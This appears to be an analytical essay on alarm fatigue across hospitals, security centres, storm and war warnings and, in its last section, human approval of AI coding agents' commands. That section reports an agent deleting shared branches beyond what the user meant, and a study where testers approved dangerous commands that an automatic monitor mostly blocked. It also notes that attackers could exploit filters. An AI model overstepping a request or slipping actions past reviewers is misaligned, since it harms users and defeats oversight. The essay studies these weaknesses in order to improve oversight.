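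Massachusetts state records document the clearest failures to respond. The Boston Globe's *State reports detail 11 patient deaths linked to alarm fatigue in Massachusetts* lists at least 11 deaths since 2005 in which staff responded inadequately or not at all to heart monitor alarms. In one case, an alarm about a monitor's battery sounded for about 75 minutes before a 77-year-old woman died of cardiac arrest. At least three deaths involved alarms for a detached sensor, and three more involved a low battery or another malfunction.

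So about half of these fatal alarms were technical. Most alarms in the Swedish emergency departments were also technical, and staff have good reason to consider them minor. But a monitor with a dead battery can't raise any alarm, however sick the patient becomes. A system that ranks alarms only by the patient's last known condition will put a low-battery alarm near the bottom. The equivalent for AI would be a routine notice that a company had stopped recording what some of its agents were doing.

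In 2013 the Joint Commission, which inspects and accredits American hospitals, warned about alarm hazards. Over three and a half years it had received reports of 98 alarm-related incidents, of which 80 ended in death, 13 in permanent loss of function and five in longer care. UCSF's *Battling Alarm Fatigue* (2013) notes that in more than 60% of the cases somebody had wrongly turned the alarm off or it was not audible everywhere it needed to be. The reports were voluntary, and the commission believed many more incidents had occurred.

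The Joint Commission responded by making alarm safety one of its national patient safety goals from 2014. According to Zhu and colleagues, the goal of reducing harm from clinical alarm systems stayed on the list every year through 2025. This broad goal suits the evidence better than a rule about fatigue would, because most of the reported incidents involved alarms that were off or that staff couldn't hear.

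### The Target breach

The best-known security case is the theft of payment card data from the American retailer Target in late 2013. Thieves took details of about 40 million cards and personal information about as many as 70 million people. In *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), US Senate Commerce Committee staff reconstructed the events from press reports and expert analyses.

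The attackers entered Target's network on November 12, using a login they had stolen from a refrigeration contractor, and installed card-copying software on the tills. Around November 28, Target's antivirus program detected suspicious behaviour on one of its servers. On November 30 the attackers installed a second program to send the card data out, and a newer detection system from FireEye raised urgent alarms about the same server. The attackers began sending data out on December 2. They updated their program around then, which set off more alarms. Target's management learned of the theft only on December 12, when the Justice Department called.

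People saw at least some of these signals. According to Dice's *Target Bosses Ignored IT Alert of Impending Breach* (2014), Target's security team in Bangalore noticed the malware on November 30 and alerted the company. Alahmadi and colleagues add that the warning went to the security centre in Minneapolis, which took no action. Dice and the Senate staff both relied on a Bloomberg Businessweek article for their accounts of the FireEye alarms, so those accounts don't corroborate each other.

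Target's own account is vaguer. Mulligan (2014), who was the company's chief financial officer, told senators in *Written Testimony Before the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, & Transportation* that the security centre had received and evaluated signs of "some intruder activity", but he did not specify which signs. He said that Target was asking "hard questions" about the judgments its staff had made.

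Overload seems an unlikely explanation. Mulligan testified that Target's software reduced more than a billion logged activities a day to a few hundred events for analysts, who opened dozens of cases. If each event took ten minutes to review, 300 would take 50 hours, a full shift for six or seven analysts. He didn't say how many analysts Target had, but a retailer of its size could presumably afford seven. Habituation doesn't fit the team in Bangalore either, because they noticed the alarm and passed it on.

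It is more plausible that Target's staff in Minneapolis discounted the alarm. The FireEye alarm had the generic name "malware.binary", from which an analyst could have learned little about its importance. The Senate staff suggested that employees might have taken it for a false positive "if the system was frequently alarming", but they had no figures on how often it did, so this is a guess. Schneier (2014), in *Details of the Target Credit Card Breach*, blamed a lack of procedures for responding to alarms, though he noted that his new company sold a product to fix that problem.

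False alarms probably did contribute in another way. FireEye's system could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's staff had turned that function off. Two experts quoted in *Target ignored its own warning system* (2014) said that most FireEye customers did the same, because the system was known to flag harmless data and could block a company's email and web traffic. If Target did so for the same reason, earlier false alarms had removed a safeguard before the real attack came. Stopping the theft then depended on a single judgment by people who had received the warning second-hand. A report about an AI system may pass through more people before it reaches someone with the power to act.

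### Cases chosen because disaster followed

Accident reports make ignoring an alarm look more dangerous than it usually is. Investigators start with a disaster and look back for alarms that people ignored, and in a place with many alarms they will often find one. But a nurse or an analyst needs to know how often an ignored alarm leads to disaster. Working that out requires a count of the ignored alarms that didn't matter, which hospitals and companies have little reason to investigate. Studies of intelligence failures before wars have the same problem.

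The Target breach shows how large the missing group can be. Suppose the company's security centre received 300 events a day and opened 50 cases. In the roughly six months between installing FireEye's system and the breach, its analysts would have decided not to open a case for about 45,000 events. Presumably nearly all of those decisions were right. The decision that became famous looks inexcusable partly because everyone now knows which alarm signalled the breach.

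The way an organisation collects reports also changes how deadly the failures appear. In the Joint Commission's voluntary reports, 80 of 98 incidents (82%) ended in death. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority's *Alarm Interventions during Medical Telemetry Monitoring* (2008) drew on a system that also collects near misses, and three of its 277 reports about alarm response (1%) involved a death. American hospitals are unlikely to differ that much in how often these failures kill. People are more likely to volunteer a report when somebody has died, and even Pennsylvania's figures leave out the lapses that nobody noticed.

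Still, one good case is enough to disprove a claim that something can't happen. Target had a $1.6 million detection system that worked and a team on duty around the clock, which shows that people may fail to act on a serious warning even after a capable detector has raised it and someone has read it. Cases can also reveal particular faults that someone can fix without knowing how common they are, such as a battery alarm that nobody is responsible for or an urgent warning with an uninformative name. They can also reveal causes that came before the alarm, such as someone turning down the volume or switching off automatic deletion because of earlier false alarms.

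## Studies that reduced or redesigned alarms

If needless alarms make people respond badly, removing them should make people respond better. Hospitals and security centres have tried many ways of doing this, but most studies of the results only counted alarms. They did not measure, for example, whether nurses reached collapsing patients sooner or missed emergencies because no alarm sounded.

| Measure | How it works | What it can cost |
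|---|---|---|
| Wider limits | The monitor sounds only for more extreme readings | Staff learn of a moderate problem later, or never |
| Patient-specific limits | A nurse sets the limits around what is normal for that patient | It takes time, and the limits may be wrong once the patient's condition changes |
| Short delay | The monitor sounds only if the reading stays out of range, for example for 15 seconds | Warnings of sudden emergencies come later too |
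| Ranking by severity | Staff see or hear the most serious alarms first | A serious alarm with a low rank waits |
| Grouping | Software presents related alarms as one case | One wrong judgement dismisses the whole group |
| Automatic filtering | Software discards alarms that resemble earlier harmless ones | Nobody sees a true alarm that the filter discards |
| Training | Staff learn to maintain sensors and adjust settings | It takes staff time, and they may set the new limits badly |

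Replacing a worn electrode can reduce false alarms without causing more misses because it gives the monitor a cleaner signal, whereas widening the alarm limits only moves the threshold.

### Fewer alarms in hospitals

Paine and colleagues found eight studies of measures that hospitals could already use, and several reported large reductions in alarms. A children's ward went from 180 alarms per patient per day to 40 after staff widened limits, added delays, changed electrodes daily and took monitors off patients who no longer needed them. A cardiac unit that widened its limits and re-ranked its alarms had 89% fewer audible ones. Five studies combined several measures, so it is unclear which measures worked. The review reports alarm counts and safety events but no response times.

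The review's clearest evidence of harm comes from a 1997 randomised trial by Rheineck-Leyssius and Kalkman in a surgical recovery room. Setting the oxygen alarm to sound at 85% instead of 90% reduced alarms by 61%, but the incidence of true low oxygen lasting more than a minute was 6%, compared with 2% at the usual setting. Presumably the alarm at 90% had prompted nurses to act before the patient got worse. If so, some alarms that looked trivial because the patient soon recovered had contributed to the recovery. The researchers also calculated that a 15-second delay would have removed about as many alarms, but would have given later warning when oxygen fell suddenly and severely.

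Only five of the eight studies checked safety. The children's ward reported that it had missed no acute deterioration, but this is weak evidence of safety if emergencies are rare. If staff catch all of 30 emergencies, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 10%.

One study did report better patient outcomes. Emergency rescues on a ward fell from 3.4 to 1.2 per 1,000 discharges, and transfers to intensive care fell by about half. However, the hospital had begun monitoring every patient's oxygen, using wide limits and delays to keep alarms down to four per patient per day. The benefit may well have come from the extra monitoring. The study is good evidence that a hospital can add monitoring without overwhelming its nurses with alarms, but it didn't test the effect of removing alarms.

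Later research has not filled the gap. Bonafide, Localio and colleagues, in *Safety Huddle Intervention for Reducing Physiologic Monitor Alarms*, randomised eight hospital units to test staff meetings about the patients with the most alarms, but the outcome they aimed to change was again the alarm rate. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* lists an American study in which adjusting heart and breathing alarm limits by 15% cut nonactionable alarms by 43%, reportedly without compromising safety. Sowan, Gomez and colleagues (2016), in *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient*, found that new default settings and teaching were not enough to reduce alarm fatigue in one intensive care unit. Ong, Vidanes and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units*, reviewed research from 2019 to 2025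 and still found little direct evidence on how well staff watch over patients after such changes.

Alarm fatigue may also hinder efforts to reduce it. In *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates*, Ruppel, De Vaux and colleagues (2018) point out that nurses may not tailor alarms to each patient because they are busy and already fatigued. Some nurses have also lacked the authority to do so. Most Israeli hospitals have historically let only doctors set alarm limits, according to Ron, Barnett and colleagues (2025) in *Alarm fatigue mitigation through nurse empowerment*.

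### Whether staff respond better

Shanmugham and colleagues tested the prediction more directly. They randomly assigned 30 nurses and nursing assistants to a simulated ward where a mannequin's monitor gave either 18 alarms at its default settings or 11 at settings modified for the patient's condition. Staff with the default settings dealt with 68.9% of their alarms and made errors on 9.5% of those. Staff with the modified settings dealt with 86.7% and made errors on 2.6% of those.

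The higher response rate does not necessarily mean that nurses neglected fewer important alarms. Both groups had the same eight actionable alarms, but the modified settings removed seven of the ten that needed no action. A nurse with the default settings who handled all eight actionable alarms and four of the others would have scored 67%, close to that group's average. The lower error rate is better evidence of an improvement. But the researchers knew in advance which alarms were unimportant, as a real hospital would not, and removed only those, so the experiment could not show whether the new settings would cause nurses to miss emergencies.

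*Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* describes an Iranian study in an intensive care unit. Observers recorded alarms for 100 hours before and 100 hours after nurses attended six workshops on monitors, ventilators and pumps. The share of responses that the observers classed as effective rose from 38.9% to 46.93%.

Over the same period, false alarms fell from 79.5% to 48.9% of the total. If the nurses already took more care over true alarms, this change alone would have raised the share of effective responses, without any change in their behaviour. The number of effective responses fell from 270 to 245, while true alarms rose from 142 to 267. Workshops should not nearly double the number of true alarms, so the patients had probably changed as well. The study had no control group, and its tables are inconsistent, giving both 33 and 69 as the number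 of breathing-rate alarms after the training. It is weak evidence that training helped and provides no evidence about whether patients did better.

A more recent study with a control group, *Improving nurses' alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder* (Topçu, Kiymaç Sari and colleagues, 2026), tested a laminated checklist placed under each monitor in one Istanbul intensive care unit for 15 days. It compared the 62 nurses in that unit with 53 nurses in three other units. In the unit with the checklist, the average response time fell from 43.0 to 35.2 seconds for low-priority alarms and from 35.5 to 30.1 seconds for medium-priority ones, while times in the other units hardly changed. Response times for critical alarms fell from 13 to 10 seconds in the checklist unit, but the control units had no critical alarms for comparison.

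The number of repeated alarms fell by only about 8% to 10%, so the checklist probably helped mainly by changing how nurses responded to alarms. But the result needs repeating, because the researchers did not assign units at random and observed each unit for just one day before and one day after. The control units also had the same average response time to medium-priority alarms on both days, 56.5 seconds, with the same spread, which would rarely happen on two separate days of observation.

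*Faster clinical response to the onset of adverse events* describes a way to improve triage without removing alarms. Sixteen nurses worked in a simulated 20-bed unit with and without a wearable device that helped them rank alarms, only 10% of which were important. The study concludes that faster triage lets nurses intervene much sooner when it matters. If that holds on real wards, hospitals may be able to get some of the benefit expected from fewer alarms without the risk of silencing a true one.

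### Taking an alarm away

The largest recent trial concerned alarms that sound when a patient at risk of falling leaves a bed or chair. Earlier research found that 52% of these alarms were false and that nurses not already in the room took an average of 65 seconds to respond, long enough for a patient to fall. Pu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment*, randomised 18 wards in Melbourne to reduce or eliminate the alarms, starting at different times.

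The hospitals decided beforehand that the alarms would be worth using only if they prevented at least two falls per 1,000 patient-days, about a fifth of the usual rate. On wards that reduced the alarms, the estimated increase was 0.22 falls per 1,000 patient-days, and the upper confidence limit was just under two. On wards told to eliminate them, the estimated increase was 0.90 and the upper limit was 3.68, so the trial could not rule out an unacceptable increase in falls. Many wards did not comply fully, and those told to eliminate alarms had none in only 29 of 45 ward-months.

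Unlike most of the other studies, this trial measured the harm that removing an alarm might do. It also indirectly tested whether needless alarms impair other work, because nurses with fewer interruptions might make fewer medication errors. Pu and colleagues found no clear change in those errors, but this was not a strong test because, on most of the wards, fewer than one patient in eight had such an alarm to begin with. The researchers did not measure how quickly nurses answered the remaining alarms.

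### Risk-based alerting

A security centre can keep all its detection rules but stop asking analysts to check each alarm separately. In risk-based alerting, every alarm adds to a running score for the user or machine involved, and analysts are notified only when the score passes a threshold. A crashing PDF reader, a new user account and heavy outgoing traffic are each common, but all three on one computer within a day may mean that malware is stealing data.

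Companies that use the method have reported striking results, including an 80% reduction in alarms. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, carried out the first systematic test. They ranked all alarms by risk, so that analysts could start at the top and work down until they ran out of time. Each alarm's score was a weighted average of five signs:

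- how many different rules the same machine had set off within about an hour (average weight 44%)
- how many alarms it had set off within about a minute (24%)
- the severity given by the rule's author (12%)
- how rare that type of alarm was (10%)
- how irregular its timing was (10%)

They tested this on eight sets of alarms, choosing the weights for each set from the other seven. Their main measure was the probability that a randomly chosen true alarm would rank above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5. The combined score averaged 0.92, compared with 0.72 for severity alone. Rarity and irregular timing did no better than chance when used alone.

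In one set, 44 of 9,186 alarms were true. An analyst who checked the top tenth of the combined ranking would have found 43 of them, compared with about 29 when ranking by severity. In another set, which had 51 true alarms, the same check would have found 50 with the combined ranking and about eight with the severity ranking. The combined ranking missed one true alarm in each set, which could matter a great deal if that alarm were the only sign of an attack.

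Even so, about 95% of the alarms in the top tenth of the first set would have been false, so analysts would still have had reason to discount them. Workload would also remain a problem, because at the centre that Yang and colleagues measured, even a tenth of the alarms on the quietest day would take 50 analysts a full shift.

The best results also require a delay of about half an hour, because that version scores each alarm using the alarms that come after it as well as those before. When Uetz and colleagues used only earlier alarms, the average fell to 0.75, barely better than severity alone. They call this drop manageable for centres that need immediate rankings, but it removes most of the method's advantage. An attacker who knows about the scoring could also try to evade it by spreading an attack over several days, although a single step often sets off several rules at once.

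Seven of the eight sets came from test networks with simulated users, and the attack in the eighth was also simulated. The test is good evidence that software can put true alarms near the top of a list, but no analysts took part, so it is still unknown whether they would trust the list or catch more attacks with it. An office that sorts AI incident reports could score several minor reports about one model in a similar way, though it would have far fewer known cases for choosing the weights.

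### Automatic filters

Other systems use machine learning to discard, rank or group alarms. Ndichu and colleagues surveyed 119 publications on such systems and treated 87 as core studies. Only nine of the 87 used real alarms from a security centre or took place in one. Six of those nine were peer-reviewed tests of a system, and members of the survey team had helped write four of the six. Another 65 relied mainly on public test data, and the remaining 13 on limited or simulated evidence. Ndichu and colleagues also found very few negative results, so failed systems have probably gone unreported.

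DeepCASE, one of the six, groups similar sequences of events so that an analyst can judge a whole group at once. It reduced analysts' workload by about 90% and underestimated the risk in fewer than 0.001% of cases. Another system recognised 99.6% of highly critical alarms, so it missed about four in every 1,000. These figures describe the software's decisions on data from particular organisations. Only one of the 87 studies tested whether a system worked in more than one environment.

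Ndichu and colleagues report that filters in use typically aim to discard fewer than 2% of true alarms. At a centre with 99 true alarms a day, that could still mean discarding about two a day. An attack may set off several alarms, so analysts could still detect it after the filter discards one. But a filter repeats its mistakes more consistently than a tired analyst does, and an attacker who learns what it discards can exploit that every time. Software that automatically approves an AI agent's commands has the same weakness.

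Many filters learn from analysts' past decisions, and Ndichu and colleagues warn that decisions made under fatigue may contain the errors a filter should correct. If tired analysts wrongly dismissed a certain kind of alarm, a filter trained on their decisions may learn to dismiss it before anyone sees it.

A centre could look for such mistakes by checking a random sample of discarded alarms, but rare errors are hard to find this way. If one discarded alarm in 10,000 is true, a sample of 1,000 will contain no true alarms about 90% of the time. Checking that sample would take an analyst about 167 hours at ten minutes per alarm.

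## Repeated false warnings of storms and war

A government minister may hear of an AI incident or a public warning about AI a few times a month, far less often than a nurse hears a monitor alarm. A town under repeated storm warnings is a closer comparison. Survey respondents in the southeastern United States lived in counties that had received an average of about 12.6 tornado warnings in five years, or about one every five months. That pace doesn't overload anyone, and habituation is unlikely because attention has months to recover. If people still respond less after false warnings, discounting is the most likely reason.

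### Tornado warnings

About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, meaning no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in effect. This share, called the false alarm ratio, varies by place, so researchers can compare how people fare in areas with high and low ratios.

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 with the local false-alarm ratio, the share of tornado warnings that no tornado followed. Tornadoes killed and injured more people where the ratio was higher, even after accounting for the tornado's strength and the length of advance warning. An increase of one standard deviation in the ratio was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries.

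Deaths matter more than survey answers, but they are indirect evidence of how people respond to warnings. Simmons and Sutter did not observe whether anyone took shelter, and places where tornadoes are hard to forecast may be more dangerous for other reasons. Even so, Simmons said in the Christian Science Monitor article *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* that reducing false alarms had merit. Since 2012, a smaller share of American forecasters' tornado warnings have been false, but in exchange the forecasters have missed more tornadoes and given less notice of the rest.

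For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned 804 people in 17 counties within a month of a tornado or tornado warning there and asked what they had done. For every ten percentage points higher a county's false alarm ratio was, the odds that someone had taken any protective action were about 18% lower, and the odds of taking shelter rather than doing nothing were about 39% lower. Someone with a 50% chance of taking any protective action in one county would have had about a 45% chance in a county whose ratio was ten points higher.

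Trainor and colleagues urge caution about this result, with good reason. Everyone in a county had the same false alarm ratio, so the study compared 17 places, and a few unusual ones could have produced much of the difference. The ratio also covered the year of the event. A real tornado would have lowered the ratio, and people who could see or hear it had more reason to shelter. That would make false alarms look more harmful than they are.

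The respondents also had little idea how often their warnings were false. Nearly two-thirds rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at one or two on a ten-point scale, although more than half of warnings were false in most areas. Their ratings did not predict whether they acted, which does not fit well with the simplest version of discounting. Respondents may have learned to respond less without forming a belief they could report, or the counties may have differed in some other way.

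In a large regional survey by Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), reported in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, people who thought the warning system was inaccurate trusted the National Weather Service less, and those with less trust were less likely to say they would protect themselves in response to a hypothetical warning. Both false alarms and missed tornadoes reduced trust. A forecaster who warns less often to keep the public's trust may therefore lose some of it when a tornado arrives without warning.

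Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no evidence that false alarms discouraged people from acting on warnings. They surveyed more than 4,000 adults in 12 southeastern states online in 2016, and matched each person to their county's warnings over the previous five years. On average, 87% or 88% of those warnings had been false, while one half of the sample put the figure at 39%. Neither the actual share of false warnings nor the number of warnings predicted whether people said they had acted on a past warning. People who thought false alarms were more frequent were slightly more likely to report having acted, with odds about 8% higher for every ten-percentage-point increase in their estimate.

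That last result may come from the wording of the questions, which asked how frequent false alarms were, not what share of warnings were false. Someone who pays close attention to the weather will notice more warnings, including false ones, and will probably also be quicker to take shelter. Respondents' estimates of false alarms and of accuracy were almost unrelated, so they did not treat the two as opposites. Those who thought warnings were accurate were also more likely to act.

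### Why the tornado studies disagree

Small samples don't explain the conflict between Lim's group and Trainor's. Taken together, Lim and colleagues' two pairs of surveys are compatible with anything from a 6% fall to a 15% rise in the odds of acting for a ten-point rise in the true ratio. Trainor and colleagues estimated an 18% fall, which is well outside that range.

The studies measured different things. Trainor's group asked about a specific event within the past month, while Lim's respondents may have been recalling a warning from years before. People who remember a warning may also be the ones who acted on it. False-alarm rates in Lim's counties were unusually similar. About 30% of respondents lived in a county where every warning had been false, and the difference between rates of 85% and 95% may be too small for anyone to notice. Simmons and Sutter could compare a wider range of places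 over 19 years, but had to infer behaviour from casualties. Ripberger's respondents only predicted their own behaviour, and because the survey was about errors in warnings, they may have felt that distrust was the consistent answer.

In Lim's survey, 58% agreed that after a false alarm they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, while 44% agreed that they would be more critical of them. These answers are compatible, since a critical listener may check the radar and then go to the basement. Respondents also reported much more relief and gratitude after a false alarm than during a warning, and no more anger. A family that spends 20 minutes in a basement may be glad that the house is still standing, whereas villagers who run up a hill because of a false warning lose an hour's work.

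Hurricanes ought to be a harder test, because evacuation can take days. In 1996, South Carolina's governor ordered almost identical evacuations of the coast for hurricanes Bertha and Fran, but both came ashore in North Carolina instead. Less than two weeks after Fran, Dow and Susan Cutter surveyed 271 residents of two coastal towns (Dow 1998, *Crying Wolf*). About 42% had left for Bertha and 60% for Fran.

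The increase doesn't prove that the first false alarm did no harm, because Fran was the stronger storm and might have led even more people to evacuate if Bertha had never happened. People's reasons for their choices are better evidence. About 76% made the same choice both times. Of the 21% who said they would not leave for another hurricane, most had stayed for both storms. Only a few of them complained that officials had cried wolf, while more thought their home was safe.

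Official advice had little influence, however. About 6% to 8% of residents named the governor's office as the most reliable source of information, compared with 15% to 18% for the Weather Channel. Among people who said their next decision would depend on circumstances, fewer than 2% mentioned official orders. Dow interprets this as a loss of credibility. But the survey had no measure from before Bertha, so residents may never have relied much on officials.

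False storm warnings therefore seem to have a modest effect at most. The studies that find an effect report that when warnings are false substantially more often, a few more people in a hundred fail to act, or deaths rise by 10 to 30 percent. Even the larger figures are far from the fable, in which the whole village stops coming. They would still matter a great deal if a small number of officials were deciding whether to act on a warning of a national catastrophe.

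### Israel in 1973

In the spring of 1973, Israel received intelligence that Egypt would attack in May. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, thought war unlikely. David Elazar, the army's chief of staff, took the threat more seriously, and the army went on heightened alert, known as Blue-White, until August. No attack came. Popular accounts describe this as a full mobilisation, but the political scientist Uri Bar-Joseph has argued that the army spent most of the money on bringing forward equipment and new units, not on calling up reservists.

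By early October, Egyptian and Syrian forces had massed on Israel's borders. Military intelligence explained the Egyptian build-up as an exercise and again judged war unlikely. The government approved a large call-up of reserves only on the morning of October 6, a few hours before both countries attacked. More than 2,500 Israeli soldiers died in the war.

Anwar Sadat, Egypt's president, encouraged the view that the false alarm in May caused the failure in October, but his evidence was a second-hand remark, and he wanted to show that his deception of Israel had worked. In his memoirs he claimed that Moshe Dayan, Israel's defence minister, had explained his hesitation by saying that Sadat had already made him mobilise twice, at a cost of $10 million each time.

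Historians generally treat the May alarm as a contributing cause but put more weight on a mistaken theory held by Israeli intelligence. According to this theory, Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and Syria would not fight without Egypt. The Agranat Commission, which investigated the failure for the Israeli government, put the theory at the centre of its account. Analysts who held it would probably have dismissed the signs of war in October even if there had been no alarm in May.

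The May alarm probably changed whom people believed. Zeira had been right and Elazar wrong, so in October the army's leaders had more reason to defer to Zeira. This differs from the usual cry-wolf story because it changed the credibility of the people interpreting the signals. Egypt's repeated exercises, in which it called up reservists and then sent them home, had the more familiar effect of making real preparations for war look routine.

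In *Analysis, War, and Decision*, Betts (1978) applies the tradeoff between misses and false alarms to intelligence, and adds that false alarms make decision-makers less sensitive to the next warning. Always preparing for the worst does not solve this, because it is very expensive and leaders soon stop treating the worst case as informative. Betts concludes that some intelligence failures are inevitable. The argument is plausible, but like the accident reports, it rests on famous failures. Successful warnings are especially hard to count here, because leaders may respond so well that the enemy calls off the attack.

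That possibility also makes it hard to say which warnings of war were false. Taking shelter doesn't affect a tornado's path, but a government that sees its opponent prepare for war may decide to wait. If the May alert deterred Egypt, the warning was correct and the response succeeded, but Israeli leaders would have seen no attack, just as after a false alarm, and might have learned to ignore the next warning.

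### Stating the odds and explaining the miss

Officials who fear a cry-wolf effect can raise the threshold for warnings, as Roulston and Smith's model suggests, or keep the threshold and say how likely the danger is. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) compared these options in an experiment, which *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) describes in more detail. Students played managers who decided whether to salt a town's roads on each of 60 winter nights. Salting cost $1,000, and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night brought a $5,000 penalty, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%.

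Most of the 354 students in the analysis received advice from a computer, which recommended salt at a different threshold for each group. Half of them also saw the probability of freezing. The costs below are nightly averages calculated from the forecast probabilities, so luck does not affect them.

| Chance of freezing at which the computer advised salt | Nights with advice to salt | Share of that advice that was a false alarm | Freezing nights missed, out of 18 | Cost with advice only | Cost with advice and probability |
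|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 68% | 0 | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 45 | 64% | 2 | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 30 | 60% | 6 | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 15 | 53% | 11 | $1,042 | $997 |

Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% made no significant difference to students' decisions or to how closely they followed the advice. Adding the probability improved both. At the 20% threshold, it saved $59 a night, nearly half the gap between what students spent with advice alone and the $920 they would have spent by always following the advice. Students given only the advice spent more than the $1,000 a night it would have cost to ignore it and always salt.

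The experiment varied false alarms only between 53% and 68%, so it gives little evidence about what would happen if a source went from mostly wrong to mostly right. The students also received dozens of warnings in a single session. In an earlier version of the task, students followed the advice for an average of only three nights before departing from it, sooner than South Carolina residents seem to have lost patience with hurricane orders.

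Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, found a similar advantage for probabilities. In their main experiment, 240 students played 100 rounds of a game in which they could pay to avoid a possible loss. Advice without a probability was better at persuading people to stick with the choice that was sensible without a forecast, while stated probabilities were better at persuading them to depart from it, which is what a warning has to do. Advice alone was also more vulnerable to the cry-wolf effect, because it sounds certain and then turns out to be wrong. Giving both captured most of the benefit of each. Explaining beforehand how the computer arrived at its advice was a poor substitute for stating the probability.

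Probabilities also seem to improve tornado warnings. PreventionWeb's *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses* reports two experiments in which people understood the danger better and trusted the warning more when it gave a probability than when it only outlined an area on a map.

However, a low probability can make people complacent. In one of LeClerc's earlier experiments, when the chance of freezing was between about 17% and 23%, students who saw the probability salted less often than students who saw only the forecast temperature, although salting was the better choice. Warnings of rare disasters could have the same problem, since a 5% chance may be ample reason to act but still sound reassuring. A forecaster could instead say how many times higher the odds are than usual, but LeClerc notes that this can make people overcautious.

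A warning agency can also explain a false alarm afterward, as Mackie advises. This advice fits the answers Trainor and colleagues got when they asked people to define a false alarm. Of those asked, 41% described a reasonable warning about a storm that then weakened or turned away, while 35% described a warning without good cause, and a few of the second group spoke of being lied to. A warning could therefore stay credible after a near miss if people knew how close the storm had come. Yet the National Weather Service had no regular way of telling the public that a warning had been false, or why.

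There is less evidence that explaining false alarms changes behaviour than that giving probabilities does. Trainor and colleagues found that how people defined a false alarm did not predict whether they took shelter, but they did not test the effect of explaining one. An honest explanation also requires knowing why the danger did not arrive. Radar can often show this within hours for a storm, but accounts still differ on whether Sadat was bluffing in May 1973 or had planned an attack and postponed it.

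## People who approve the actions of AI agents

Studies of approval prompts are the closest thing to a direct test of alarm fatigue in AI oversight. A programmer supervising an AI agent may get dozens of these prompts in a day, and researchers can insert a dangerous request among the harmless ones and count how many people refuse it.

### What the agent asks

Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code to fix a bug. The agent reads the files, edits one, runs the program, looks at the result and tries again. With prompts switched on, it can read and search files without approval, but it needs approval to change a file or run most commands. The programmer can allow the action, refuse it, or turn off future prompts for that kind of command.

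Most prompts need no action, because the agent is usually doing what the programmer wanted. A prompt for a harmful action can look much the same. In an example that Anthropic adapted from its incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a program's code). The agent tried to delete branches on a shared server, although the user might have meant only those on their own machine. To spot the problem, a reviewer would have to compare the command with the original request.

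Users approve 97% of Claude Code's prompts, according to Anthropic, which earlier gave a figure of 93%. Such high rates are possible without carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of commands if that share were harmless. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting work, and takes the contrast as a sign that approving single commands has become a reflex. But a plan gives people more to disagree with, and they may reject one because they prefer another method. The rejections do show that users still read some of what the agent sends them.

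Many people also turn off some or all approval prompts. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule approving some commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts switched off entirely. Both are suppression rules, so the commands they cover run without a prompt, however attentive the user is.

### Anthropic's experiment

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous would run if the tester approved it.

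Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic gave the same commands to its automatic check, an AI model that judges whether an action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it. The check blocked 937 of them (89%), and its performance did not change with session length.

Testers added little to the check. They refused only six of the 116 commands it let through. Blocking every command that the tester refused or the check flagged would have caught 89.6%, barely more than the check caught alone.

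The drop from 17% to 5% is consistent with alarm fatigue. But even early on, testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands. If all 1,053 had done as well as the early group, they would have caught about 179 commands, only 36 more than they did. By that estimate, fatigue within the session accounts for about 4% of the 910 misses.

That estimate could be too low, because habituation can set in after a few prompts and the "early" group may include people who had already seen several. It could also be too high, because only testers who got through more than 50 prompts could contribute to the late figure. People who approve everything quickly probably get through more prompts, and they may have been careless from the start. Anthropic does not report whether it placed the dangerous command at random. A fairer comparison would include only testers who got through more than 50 prompts, and would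 compare those who met the dangerous command early with those who met it late.

Anthropic published these results to support its switch to the automatic check, so it had a reason to want people to do badly. It also chose the commands and did not list them. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, the check missed 17%, or about nine. With so few cases, that isn't clearly worse than the 11% it missed in the experiment. Some of the 52 cases were collected because an employee had refused the action, so people working on real projects do sometimes catch a dangerous action.

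### Why fresh reviewers approve dangerous actions

Some testers may have been inattentive from the first prompt of the experiment because they had already approved thousands of harmless prompts at work. If so, the 4% estimate would not include most of the fatigue, which developed before the study began. Anthropic gives no figures on how much the testers had used such agents before, so we can't tell whether this happened.

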